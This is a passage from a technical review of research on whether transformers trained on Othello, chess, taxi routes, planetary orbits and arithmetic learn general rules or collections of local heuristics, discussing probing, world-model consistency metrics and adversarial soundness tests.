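The evidence about the second job is more systematic. Across 60,000 boards, the same project found 610 neurons that detect almost without error when one or more patterns make a certain move legal. Such neurons in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of all patterns. With a looser standard of accuracy and fewer restrictions on the neurons, the share rose to 90.6%.

These shares understate how many of the useful patterns the neurons cover. The project counted 1,036 patterns across all 64 squares, but 76 of them are for the four centre squares, where no move is ever legal because those squares are full from the start. A network with a neuron for every useful pattern would therefore score 92.7%. If none of the patterns found were for centre squares, the neurons covered about 81% of the useful patterns by the strict standard and 98% by the loose one.

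Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), two of whom had worked on the earlier project, automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. For each neuron they fitted a decision tree, which predicts the neuron's activity through a branching series of yes-or-no tests on the contents of each square, the latest move and the discs it flipped. Trees fitted on 6,000 games explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (about 45%) in layer 5. Neurons that the trees described well were most common in layers 5 and 6, where earlier research had located the prediction of legal moves.

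The method favours short patterns, because no path through a tree has more than four tests. Describing a corner pattern exactly takes one test for the empty corner, one for each opposing disc and one for the disc at the far end. Four tests are therefore enough only for lines with one or two opposing discs, which are 6 of the 18 patterns. The method could fail to describe a neuron that detected a longer line perfectly.

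Singh and colleagues then took whole layers and replaced the neurons that their trees described well with the trees' outputs. The network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they instead removed the same neurons or fixed each at its average activity, performance dropped sharply, most of all in layers 5 and 6. The trees therefore capture most of what these neurons contribute to the output.

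In a narrower experiment, Singh and colleagues tested whether the neurons for one pattern matter only for that pattern. For each of the 60 squares, they picked two short patterns that make a move there legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column, and randomly chose one as the target. They switched off every neuron whose tree responded to the target pattern, then compared positions where only the target made the move legal with positions where only the other pattern did.

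| Effect on the move | All 60 squares: target / other | 48 squares outside the central 4×4: target / other |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability, in percentage points | 5.7 / 3.1 | 6.2 / 3.1 |
| Probability below 10% of its original value | 28.7% / 9.4% of cases | 34.4% / 7.9% |
| Below 5% | 19.1% / 6.2% | 23.9% / 4.0% |
| Below 1% | 5.8% / 1.5% | 7.7% / 0.8% |

Singh and colleagues summarise the effect as 5 to 10 times stronger for the target pattern. That is true of the two strictest measures on the outer squares, but the average fall in probability is only about twice as large. In most positions, the move keeps more than a tenth of its original probability after every neuron assigned to its pattern is removed. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms must be contributing, and mention that their trees would miss circuits that carry changes of ownership across the board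 from one move to the next.

The network's accuracy hardly changed, falling from 99.996% to 99.4% even in the target positions. A prediction counted as correct if, in a position with K legal moves, the K most probable squares were all legal. Illegal squares have probabilities close to zero, so a legal move can lose most of its probability and still rank above them. The network could therefore get much worse at handling a pattern with little change in this score.

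### A distributed rule or an approximation

One interpretation of these findings is that the network has the rule in distributed form. Hardware that checks every line at once needs a separate check for each line, so even a correct program rewritten for it would look like hundreds of local tests. In Othello-GPT, each test looks for an empty square, a run of opposing discs and one of the player's own, so one sentence can describe them all. Li and colleagues' interventions showed that the tests also work on boards that no game can reach. On this reading, the local neurons are how the network stores the rule, and finding them is no reason to doubt that it has the rule.

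Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, add some support from the board code. Ordinary linear probes use 192 separate directions, one for each combination of a square and its contents. Lee and colleagues instead gave each square a vector r and each of the three possible contents a vector f, and scored a combination as

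score = rᵀ B f

where B is a matrix computed from the activations. This probe reached 99% accuracy with 52 numbers for each square and two for each kind of contents. The vectors for the squares also reflected the layout of rows and columns, which nobody had given the network. By changing B, they could alter several squares at once and get almost exactly the right legal moves for the new board, though they tried many intervention strengths for each position.

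The compression is mild, though. With 64 numbers for each square, a probe of this form could reproduce any set of linear probes, whether or not the network's representation had shared parts. The evidence for sharing is therefore the drop from 64 to 52 and the layout. That evidence is also about how the network represents the board, and a network could store all squares in a common format and still need a separate detector for every line.

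The opposing reading is that the network has learned an approximation, which is only as good as the range of patterns it covers. A person can summarise the list of local rules in one sentence, but the network need not use that summary. If the neuron for row 4 doesn't help in row 5, training has to include enough examples for both. The network may then have poor detectors, or none, for patterns that rarely decide whether a move is legal, and a test on typical games will seldom reveal this. The amount of data the models need fits this account. Two million random games were not enough to make Yuan and Søgaard's language models reliable, even though the rule can be stated in one sentence.

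The evidence seems to favour the view that the model uses many local rules, rather than one general rule, to work out the legal moves from a known board, since the detectors cover nearly every useful pattern and the interventions produce the right moves.

The case is weaker for working out the board, where the best evidence is one neuron whose condition is sometimes wrong. Nobody has shown that the corrections in later layers always catch the errors. Training can produce something closer to a procedure in other networks. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that the chess engine Leela Chess Zero represents future best moves internally, and that its choice of move depends on those representations in some positions.

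### Observations that would separate the two

The most direct test is to withhold a pattern from training, for instance every position where six opposing discs on the diagonal make A1 legal. A network that uses one shared computation should still recognise A1 as legal in those positions, whereas one that relies on a list of local rules should not. The experimenter has to remove the whole positions, because removing only the moves to A1 would teach the network that A1 is never played there. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) proves that a standard transformer layer can compute any rule that depends on a cell and its two neighbours, but describes this as a result about capacity, which leaves open what the layer will learn in training.

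Rare patterns can help test whether the network uses a list of local rules or a shared computation, without retraining it. If it uses a list, its errors on a pattern should depend on how often that pattern occurred in training, even when the comparison is between two lines of the same length in different parts of the board. If it uses a shared computation, location should matter little. Cao and colleagues group the probability of illegal moves by the rule each move breaks, which does not settle the question because the test requires comparing errors by the length and location of lines.

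A third test uses positions where cues conflict. For example, when a player has moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, but the row contains no capture, neuron 421 shifts the network's representation of the board in the wrong direction. An experimenter could search for positions where many such neurons are wrong at once. A network that adds up their effects should fail more often as their number grows, while the true rule gives the correct answer regardless of how many cues are misleading.

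No finite set of results can prove that a network follows one particular rule. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, make this point with the philosopher Saul Kripke's example of "quus", an operation that equals addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If someone has only added numbers below 57, their answers fit both operations. A similar rule for Othello would match the real one except when a line contains six opposing discs. But unlike addition, which has infinitely many cases, Othello has only 960 patterns, so a researcher can test every pattern on many boards.

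### The same dispute about arithmetic

The same problem arises with arithmetic in general-purpose models. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers were enough for most of the performance, and 91% of these matched a simple numerical condition. One, for example, responds when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180. Each neuron makes the right answer slightly more probable, and together they usually make it the top choice. Switching off all neurons of one type reduced accuracy on the prompts they apply to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Nikankin and colleagues called this mechanism a "bag of heuristics". They accepted that heuristics could be enough for legal moves in a board game, but argued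 that no heuristic is likely to cover all of arithmetic.

Later work found more organisation among arithmetic heuristic neurons. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) showed that three Llama models each use a common set of these neurons for arithmetic written as symbols, word problems and Python code. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying these neurons' activity from the successful run to the failed one corrected more than 97% of addition and subtraction errors.

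*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) shows how 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B compute a sum together. The neurons form groups, and each group represents the remainder of the sum after division by one of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. For 18 + 4, one group represents that the sum is even, another that it leaves remainder 2 after division by 5, and only 22 fits all the groups' remainders. Switching off the 28 neurons cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off the layer's other feed-forward neurons instead left accuracy at 86%. The model also uses the 28 neurons to work out which month comes six months after August. It computes 6 + 8 = 14, then converts 14 to February.

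Individually, these neurons look much like the heuristics Nikankin and colleagues described. One responds when the first number is a multiple of five and the second leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by five. We can tell that the neurons carry out addition only by studying how they combine, and Feucht and colleagues tested this only for numbers up to 100. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) therefore treats addition in such models as several interacting mechanisms that share one name. So even a complete catalogue of Othello-GPT's local neurons cannot show whether the model applies a general rule or many local ones until somebody works out how the neurons combine.

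## Testing whether a model treats equivalent histories alike

Researchers can also test for a rule without examining the network's internals, by comparing its predictions after different histories. If two games of Othello reach the same state, a model that has learned the rules should accept the same continuations after both. Vafa and colleagues developed measurements based on this idea in 2024 and found that models that almost never produce invalid output often score badly on them.

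### Why valid moves are weak evidence

Vafa and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simplified version of Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns that hold n discs each, and they continue until the board is full, even if somebody gets four in a row. The only illegal move is to a full column, so the state is the number of discs in each column. Now take a predictor that ignores the game and always gives each column a probability of one-seventh. A column can contain anything from 0 to n discs, so the share of states in which no column is full is

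(n / (n + 1))^7

With n = 1,000, this is 99.3%. In those states, any move the predictor makes is legal, although it has no information about the board.

Vafa and colleagues also prove that a model recovers the whole automaton if and only if it allows exactly the valid next tokens after every valid sequence. This is because a sequence is valid when each token is valid given the tokens before it, so a model that is right about every next token is also right about every whole sequence.

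The Connect-4 predictor is right at 99% of steps but has recovered none of the automaton. While every column has room, states differ only in which moves will become illegal later, and a test of the next move cannot detect that difference. For one pair of boards in the paper, some sequences of four moves are legal on one board and illegal on the other, but about 8.8 × 10^27 sequences of 29 moves are legal on both.

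### The boundary between two states

The new measures rest on a theorem that Myhill and Nerode proved in the 1950s. Two histories are equivalent if exactly the same continuations are legal after both. The smallest automaton for a language has one state for each class of equivalent histories. So for any two different states, at least one continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other, though that continuation may be long.

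Vafa and colleagues define the boundary from state q₁ to state q₂ as the set of minimal continuations that are legal from q₁ but not from q₂. A continuation is minimal if removing its last token would make it legal from both states.

A tiny Connect-4 board illustrates this. It has two columns, A and B, which hold three discs each. After the one-move history "A", there is room for two more discs in column A and three in column B, and after "B" it is the other way round. Any two further moves are legal in both cases, so looking only one or two moves ahead reveals no difference. A continuation is on the boundary from the first state to the second if it ends with its third disc in B and puts at most two in A before that. There are ten of these: BBB, three with one A (ABBB, BABB and BBAB), and six with two.

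Suppose a model rejects a column only if the last three moves were all in that column. This heuristic never rejects a legal move, because three discs fill a column. After "A" the model correctly accepts all ten boundary continuations. After "B" it should reject all ten, but it rejects only BBB, because a move in A interrupts the run in the other nine.

Two numbers describe this performance. Write L_W(q) for the continuations that are legal from state q, L_M(s) for those that the model accepts after history s, and B_W and B_M for the true boundary and the model's own. Then, for histories s₁ and s₂ that lead to q₁ and q₂,

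recall = |B_W(q₁, q₂) ∩ (L_M(s₁) − L_M(s₂))| / |B_W(q₁, q₂)|

precision = |B_M(s₁, s₂) ∩ (L_W(q₁) − L_W(q₂))| / |B_M(s₁, s₂)|

Recall is the share of the true boundary that the model reproduces, which is one-tenth here. Precision is the share of the model's boundary that is also in the true boundary. The model's boundary contains only BBB, which is in the true boundary, so its precision is 100%. A predictor that accepts everything has a recall of zero.

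The distinction measures average these two numbers over pairs of histories that lead to different states. The compression measure uses pairs that lead to the same state. The true boundary for these pairs is empty, so any difference is an error. For example, "AB" and "BA" produce the same board, but the heuristic model rejects BBB after "AB" and accepts it after "BA", so this pair scores zero.

Real boundaries are too large to list, so to measure compression, Vafa and colleagues take a pair of equivalent histories, sample 30 continuations from the model after the first, and check whether the model also accepts them after the second. They count a token as accepted if the model gives it a probability above a threshold ε, normally 1%. The pair fails if the model rejects any of the 30 continuations after the second history.

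### Taxi routes through Manhattan

For their main study, Vafa and colleagues used the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan from early 2014 and a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence consists of an origin and a destination, followed by the compass direction of each street along a route and an end marker. The state is the current intersection and the destination, so there are about 21 million states.

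They made three sets of routes. The first contains the shortest route for each ride (2.9 million sequences). The second contains the shortest routes after they randomly changed the length of every street to imitate traffic (31 million). The third contains random walks from random intersections and does not use the rides (91 million). They trained transformers from scratch on each set and kept an 89-million-parameter model for the first and 1.5-billion-parameter models for the other two.

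When they asked for routes between new pairs of places, 96–99% of the models' routes were valid. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time. Older tests also gave excellent results, including a linear probe for the current intersection:

| Training routes | Valid next turn | Probe finds intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
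|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 3% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random | 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The two models trained on shortest routes do badly on every new measure. The model trained on random routes distinguishes different states almost perfectly, but half the time it treats two routes to the same state differently. Its compression score would be 100% if the test compared only the next turn, so the differences appear in later turns.

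The 50% may reflect only rare mismatches, because one mismatch is enough to fail a pair. Thirty continuations can easily contain a thousand turns. If mismatches were independent and occurred at one turn in 1,500, about half of the pairs would fail.

Vafa and colleagues then tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes. Their algorithm starts with the real intersections and adds the real streets that the routes follow. When a route takes a turn that does not exist, the algorithm adds a new street, choosing the one that makes the most subsequent turns valid. In the main version, a new street can be at most half a mile long. The map for the model trained on random routes was a tangle, with streets that leave in one direction and arrive from another, and flyovers across whole blocks. As a control, they altered directions in valid routes so that the share of routes containing an error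 matched the model's. The map drawn from these routes looked much more like Manhattan.

The routes used to draw these maps had origins and destinations chosen differently from those in the training routes, and the share of valid routes fell to 65–80%. But maps drawn from more typical routes, over 95% of which were valid, were also incoherent.

The control does not rule out that a model has the right map but computes its position incorrectly. Its next directions would then suit the wrong intersection, and the algorithm could fit them only by adding a street from the true location to somewhere near the mistaken one, which would produce flyovers. The control routes contain no such jumps, because they continue from the correct intersection after the altered direction.

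*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) gives some support to this explanation. It analysed the inside of the model trained on random routes and found a "highly faithful internal map" of Manhattan. It distinguishes between representing the map, tracking a position on it and using both to choose a turn, any of which might fail. The tangled map is therefore good evidence that the model behaves inconsistently, but not that it lacks a map.

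The inconsistency also had practical effects. Vafa and colleagues had each model choose a route turn by turn, but randomly replaced some of its choices with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability. With a 1% chance of replacement at each turn, the share of valid routes from the model trained on shortest routes fell from 99% to 66%. Routes average about 40 turns, so about a third would contain a detour, which suggests that a single detour usually made the route invalid. With a 10% chance, only 6% of its routes were valid. The model trained on random routes still produced 93% valid routes with a 50% chance of replacement, and 51% with a 75% chance.

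Vafa and colleagues attribute this fragility to incoherent world models, but every detour also takes a model trained only on shortest routes outside its training data. The model trained on random routes handles detours well despite failing half the compression tests. Across these three models, handling detours well is associated with distinguishing states well, and a moderate compression score does little visible harm.

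Next-token training does little to make a model's predictions consistent several turns ahead. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) trained models to predict several tokens at once, and this improved their compression scores on the taxi routes.

### Othello and seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on the two versions of Othello-GPT.

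| Training games | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid games with 1% random detours | With 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0% | 65% | 27% | 66% | 5% |
| Random | 98% | 99% | 100% | 99% | 97% |

The score of 98% is impressive because a pair is easy to fail. The two histories in a pair probably differ only in their opening moves, since random games rarely reach the same board later, but the continuations run to the end of the game.

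Some of the gap between the two models comes from the test. A good predictor of championship games gives legal but bad moves very low probabilities, so the test counts those moves as rejected. The test histories also come from random play, which is unfamiliar to the model trained on championship games.

The detours show that the championship model has a real weakness as well, because they depend only on the model's top choice and not on a threshold. After a few odd but legal moves, that choice is usually illegal at some point in the game. The model trained on random games had over a hundred times as many games to learn from, and they contained odd positions of every kind, so it had to learn a method that works after almost any legal history. Championship games follow a much narrower range of lines, and patterns specific to those lines are often enough to predict them.

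General-purpose language models from 2024 and earlier also failed a version of the test. The models had to work out how three people sit in three seats from statements such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1". When two different sets of statements leave the same arrangements open, a model should judge the same further statements possible after either set. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a unique answer, but its judgements were consistent in this way for only 21% of states. The best of the eight models reached 53%. The models reasoned in words before answering, so some of the inconsistency may come from slips in reasoning.

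### Testing what a model learns from a few examples

A model that has learned the state should easily learn new tasks that depend on it. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a test called an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to extrapolate in some ways rather than others when the examples leave several possibilities open.

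For games, the test works as follows:

1. Give every state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the model on 100 labelled histories, which means continuing its training briefly on this new task.
3. Record the labels it predicts for other histories.
4. Repeat with 100 different sets of labels, each time starting from the original model.

No prediction for an unlabelled state is right or wrong, because its label was random. The test instead measures whether predictions follow the states. Write φ(x) for the state after history x and m(x) for the fine-tuned model's prediction. Two measures, before rescaling, are

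respecting state = P( m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′) )

distinguishing state = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. A transformer trained on random Othello games scored 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it, although its top move was legal 99.9% of the time. They conclude that such models do not rely on the state of the board when they learn new tasks.

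Their own controls weaken this conclusion. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by this test, training made the model no better at respecting the board and worse at distinguishing boards. But training helped on natural tasks that depend on the board. Accuracy rose from 75% to 96% at judging which colour has more discs, and from 86% to 97% at judging whether Black has more discs in the top or bottom half. The test's random labels may partly explain the difference, because a network that represents the board square by square will tend to give similar answers for boards that differ in only a few squares. This helps when counting discs, but it lowers the score for distinguishing boards with unrelated labels.

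Different boards can have the same set of legal moves. The transformer scored 0.46 at distinguishing boards that shared their legal moves, compared with 0.63 for boards whose legal moves differed. The other four kinds of network that Vafa and colleagues tested showed the same pattern. When they fine-tuned models to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed boards often contained wrong discs but still had exactly the right legal moves. The researchers suggest that models group states by their legal next moves and recover only enough of the board to work those out.

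This fits the training task, which rewards only predicting the next move. A transformer can also look back at the earlier moves at every turn, so it has less need to work out in advance which discs will matter later. The suggestion need not conflict with the finding that linear probes can read almost the whole board from Othello-GPT. A probe trained on many labelled boards can find information that is present in the activations, while fine-tuning on 100 examples shows which information the network uses most readily.

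### Planets, Kepler and Newton

Vafa and colleagues also applied the test to planetary orbits. They trained a transformer on simulated positions of planets in 10 million solar systems, and it predicted new orbits almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. A program that searches for formulas found a different, nonsensical law in each of five samples of the model's predictions, and three of the formulas left out the distance. When the same program analysed predictions from a simple method that received the true masses and positions, it found Newton's law every time.

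*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of this failure to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so neighbouring positions started training with unrelated vectors. Liu and colleagues could recover only rough positions from those vectors even after training, and a model cannot compute the force without accurate distances.

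In a simpler simulation, Liu and colleagues gave transformers exact coordinates and added some noise during training. When a model received only the last two positions, a linear probe could recover the force from its activations almost perfectly. When a model received the last 100, the probe recovered the force less accurately, but it could recover the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly. The model given 100 positions also predicted orbits better.

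Kepler described orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them by forces, and either description is enough to predict how an orbit continues. A model that fails a test for Newton's law may therefore have learned another accurate regularity. Liu and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, so we don't know whether their models use the quantities that the probes found. In physics, the researcher also has to decide which description counts as the state. This is less of a problem in games, where the legal continuations alone determine the states, by the Myhill-Nerode theorem.

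### Soundness, completeness and the threshold

The compression and distinction measures also depend on the threshold ε, which the researcher chooses. Let A(s) be the set of tokens that a model accepts after history s, and W(s), as before, the set that the rules allow. For whole sets, a model is sound if, after every valid history, A(s) contains only tokens in W(s), and complete if A(s) contains all of them. A model that is both sound and complete has recovered the automaton. The Connect-4 predictor that accepts every column is complete but unsound.

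A transformer gives every token some probability above zero. Without a threshold, it would accept everything, so it would be complete but never sound. Raising ε removes illegal tokens from A(s), but eventually it removes legal ones too. The effect on the taxi model trained on random routes is large:

| Threshold ε | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
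| 10% | 16% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 79% | 100% | 97% |
| 0.0001% | 99% | 99% | 11% |

Vafa and colleagues argue that the conclusion is stable because no threshold gives a perfect score on all three measures. That is true, but scores of 79%, 100% and 97% describe a much better model than 16%, 100% and 100%, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one threshold over another. At the usual threshold, a turn with a probability of 1.1% after one history and 0.9% after another counts as a full disagreement. The ranking of the models is more robust, since the model trained on random routes also came out best when they accepted a fixed number of the most probable choices, or the smallest set of choices that reached a given total probability.

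The 1% threshold can also hide errors. Most illegal moves in whole games sampled from Othello-GPT probably have probabilities below it.

Balogh and Jelasity call the threshold "ad hoc" and avoid it by considering only the token that a model picks. This lets them search for valid histories after which the model picks an illegal token, and study rules too complex for any finite automaton. However, their method does not measure completeness.

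### What valid examples alone can teach

There is also a theoretical reason to expect soundness without completeness. In 1967, Mark Gold studied a learner that sees only valid strings from an unknown language, one at a time. An adversary chooses the order but must eventually show every string in the language. After each string, the learner names a language from a list of candidates. It succeeds if, from some point on, it always names the right one. Gold proved that no learner can do this for every language that a finite automaton can describe.

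*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) gives a short proof of this kind of impossibility, using sets of whole numbers in place of languages. In a simplified version, the candidates are "all whole numbers from a upwards", for every whole number a, and "all whole numbers", including negative ones. Suppose some learner succeeds on all of them. The adversary shows 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on until the learner names "from 0 upwards", which it must eventually do because that could be the right answer. The adversary then shows −1 and continues upwards until the learner names "from −1 upwards", then shows −2, and so on. The adversary eventually shows every whole number, so the right answer is "all whole numbers". But the learner has named a wrong set infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption that it succeeds.

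The argument works because a valid example can rule out a candidate only if the candidate leaves that example out. A candidate that contains the whole language and more includes every valid example, so none of them can show that it is too large.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan then changed the task so that the learner only has to produce new valid strings, without naming the language. This is easy with the sets above, since any number larger than those shown so far is valid. They proved that a learner can do this for every countable list of infinite candidate languages, which covers all finite automata and context-free grammars.

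Generating from the first candidate on the list that fits the examples fails if that candidate contains the whole true language and more, because no example will ever rule it out. Their method instead looks for "critical" candidates, which fit the examples and are contained in every earlier candidate that fits. The true language becomes critical, and stays critical, once the examples have ruled out every earlier candidate that does not contain it. Any critical candidate further down the list must then be a subset of the true language. The learner therefore considers a longer stretch of the list at each step and generates from the last critical candidate in it. From some point on, all the strings it generates are valid, although it cannot confirm that it has reached that point.

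The method generates valid strings, but it may draw them from ever smaller parts of the language and so leave out most of what the rules allow.

These results do not limit what models of board games can learn. A transformer does not search a list of candidate languages, and the set of legal Othello games is finite, whereas Kleinberg and Mullainathan assume infinite languages. Ordinary training data also show how often moves occur, which the adversary's examples do not. If a candidate rule would allow a move in a thousand random games but the move never appears in them, it is probably illegal. Random play, unlike championship play, therefore indirectly supplies the negative examples that Gold's learner never gets.

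## Chess models in positions unlike their training games

Two research groups have tested chess models in unfamiliar positions, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 models and built an opponent that could force most of them into an illegal move in most games. None of the models was sound, meaning that each made an illegal move in at least one valid game. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, found that a chess model nearly always moved legally in kinds of position that they had removed from its training data. Most of the conflict disappears when the results are expressed in the same units, but the two studies also gave the models different tasks.

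### An opponent that searches for illegal replies

Balogh and Jelasity trained transformers with 12 layers and 86 million parameters on six sets of games, written in the notation Toshniwal and colleagues had used. Three sets contain 500,000, two million and ten million random legal games. The other three contain 500,000 high-quality games from the Millionbase database, eight million games in which the chess engine Stockfish played White against engines of varying strength, and 16 million human games from the Lichess website. No training game was longer than 150 moves, counting each player's moves separately.

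They trained four models on each set. One learned the usual task of predicting the next token. Another learned to predict all the legal options at once. Its target gave equal probability to every square with a movable piece and then, once a piece was chosen, to every square that piece could reach. Unlike records of strong play, this target separates illegal moves from bad ones. The last two models combined these objectives with a linear probe, trained alongside the network to predict the board position, to encourage the network to keep track of the pieces.

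In the test, the model plays Black and always chooses its most probable move. Each of 1,000 games begins with a ten-move opening from the training games. White may make only legal moves and succeeds if the model ever replies illegally. The strongest opponent knows the rules and has access to the model's probabilities. On each turn it does the following:

1. Try every legal move for White and run the model on the resulting game.
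2. For each, find the illegal reply to which the model gives the highest probability.
3. Play the move for which that probability is greatest.

A variant adds up the probabilities of the illegal replies instead of using only the largest. The table gives results for this variant and for an opponent that moves at random. Each cell gives the figure for the model trained on the next token, then the figure for the model trained on all legal options, both without the extra probe.

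| Training games | Legal moves in test games | Games failed against random opponent | Games failed against steering opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 500,000 | 96.3% / 95.4% | 95.4% / 97.5% | 100% / 100% |
| Random, 2 million | 99.1% / 98.6% | 85.4% / 93.1% | 99.9% / 99.9% |
| Random, 10 million | 99.86% / 99.85% | 67.3% / 87.4% | 99.4% / 96.7% |
| Millionbase, 500,000 | 96.4% / 96.7% | 82.3% / 99.4% | 100% / 100% |
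| Stockfish, 8 million | 99.77% / 99.91% | 14.9% / 91.3% | 64.4% / 98.5% |
| Lichess, 16 million | 99.85% / 99.98% | 10.7% / 91.4% | 48.1% / 95.1% |

Across all four objectives, the models trained on the three largest sets made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time in test games. The steering opponent still succeeded in more than half of its games against 22 of the 24 models. The two exceptions were both trained to predict the next token of Lichess games. The original version of the opponent succeeded in about 39% of games against one and about 35% against the other, which had the extra probe.

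A model also fails if it declares the game over when it is not. Against the next-token model trained on ten million random games, the original steering opponent forced a false ending in 50% of games and an illegal move in 45%. For most combinations of model and opponent, though, illegal moves were more common. False endings are harder to interpret in models trained on human games. Of the Lichess games, 70% stop before the rules require it, usually because a player has resigned after a blunder, so a model that ends a game early may be copying a resignation.

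### Games that pass move 150

The Lichess model trained on all legal options has the best record in ordinary test games. Puzzlingly, it fails in 91% of games against a random opponent, compared with 11% for the next-token model (last row of the table).

The length of the games probably explains most of this. When Balogh and Jelasity plotted failures by move number, many models suddenly became unreliable after move 150, where the longest training games had ended. This was especially true of models trained on all legal options in large data sets. The next-token model has learned to play reasonably well, and its games lasted 50 moves on average after the opening, presumably because it checkmates a random opponent quickly. The other model has no preference for good moves, and its games lasted 132 moves on average, so many must have passed move 150.

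A separate tally of illegal moves and false endings supports this explanation. For the Lichess model trained on all legal options, these failures add up to only 17% of games against the random opponent, not 91%. Balogh and Jelasity do not explain the gap, but it is widest for the models whose games ran longest, so the tally may leave out failures after move 150. If so, this model breaks a rule in about one game in six by then.

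Balogh and Jelasity infer from the collapse that the models do not use an abstract representation of the board that is independent of sequence length. However, a transformer also receives each token's place in the sequence, and training did not cover places beyond the longest game. A network could represent the board correctly at move 140 and fail at move 160 because the place information had become unfamiliar. Balogh and Jelasity also trained 24 models with the Llama architecture, which encodes the distances between tokens instead of their absolute places. The one trained on all legal options in Lichess games failed against a random opponent in 89% of games, almost as often as its counterpart. This makes the alternative explanation less likely but does not rule it out, since long games also contain unfamiliar distances. Either way, the models stop following the rules at a point that has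 no significance in chess.

### Random openings

The next-token models trained on large sets of purposeful games look much sounder than the others. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that this was because such a model concentrates on a few good moves and so tends to bring the game back to familiar positions. To test this, they replaced the familiar openings with random legal ones that did not occur in training. These are the failure rates of the Lichess next-token model:

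| Opening | Random opponent | Opponent that plays the model's least expected legal move | Steering opponent (original version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 familiar moves | 11% | about 7% | about 39% |
| 20 random moves | 24% | 17% | 67% |
| 40 random moves | 36% | 27% | 79% |
| 60 random moves | 50% | 37% | 86% |

The middle opponent uses the detour test from Vafa and colleagues. It never exposed more errors in this model than random moves did, which suggests that playing unexpected moves is an inefficient way to find a model's errors.

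The random openings are longer than the familiar ones, so the comparison varies both length and familiarity. But length alone probably doesn't explain the rise, because Lichess games average 70 moves and the model is reliable throughout typical games. The rules are the same after a random opening as after a sensible one, so a model that applied them generally should be equally reliable after both. This model's reliability depends on how closely the game resembles the games people play.

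### A model that receives the board

Mészáros and colleagues trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to output a single move for a given chess position, without the game's earlier moves as input. The position is written in a standard notation called FEN, which gives the contents of every square, whose turn it is, the castling rights and a few other details. The training data were about 525 million positions from Lichess games, each labelled with the move that Stockfish rated best.

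Before training, the researchers removed every position in which a player had more pieces of some type than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. These positions, fewer than one in 200, arise only when a pawn reaches the far side of the board and turns into another piece. The researchers also tested the model on starting positions from Chess960, a variant in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order, and on shuffled positions that even Chess960 does not allow. The most extreme boards contained two kings, two to four white rooks and between three and 15 white knights.

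| Test positions | Legal moves | Same choice as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles of a familiar kind | 100% | 70.5% |
| Game positions of a familiar kind | 100% | 56.3% |
| Puzzles of the removed kinds | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Game positions with two bishops on one colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.45% | 22.7% |
| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0% | 22.8% |
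| Boards crowded with knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

Mészáros and colleagues call the legality results strong rule extrapolation, meaning that the model still obeys the rules on inputs excluded from training. Each figure is less impressive the easier it is to move legally on those boards.

The Chess960 result is weaker than it looks. At the start of a game, every pawn can advance one or two squares, whatever stands behind it, so a program that always pushed the queen's pawn would score 100%. Of the model's 959 first moves listed in the paper, 851 were pawn moves. The 34 illegal moves must all be among the other 108, so when the model's move depended on where the shuffled pieces stood, it was illegal nearly a third of the time, even though 96.45% of all its first moves were legal.

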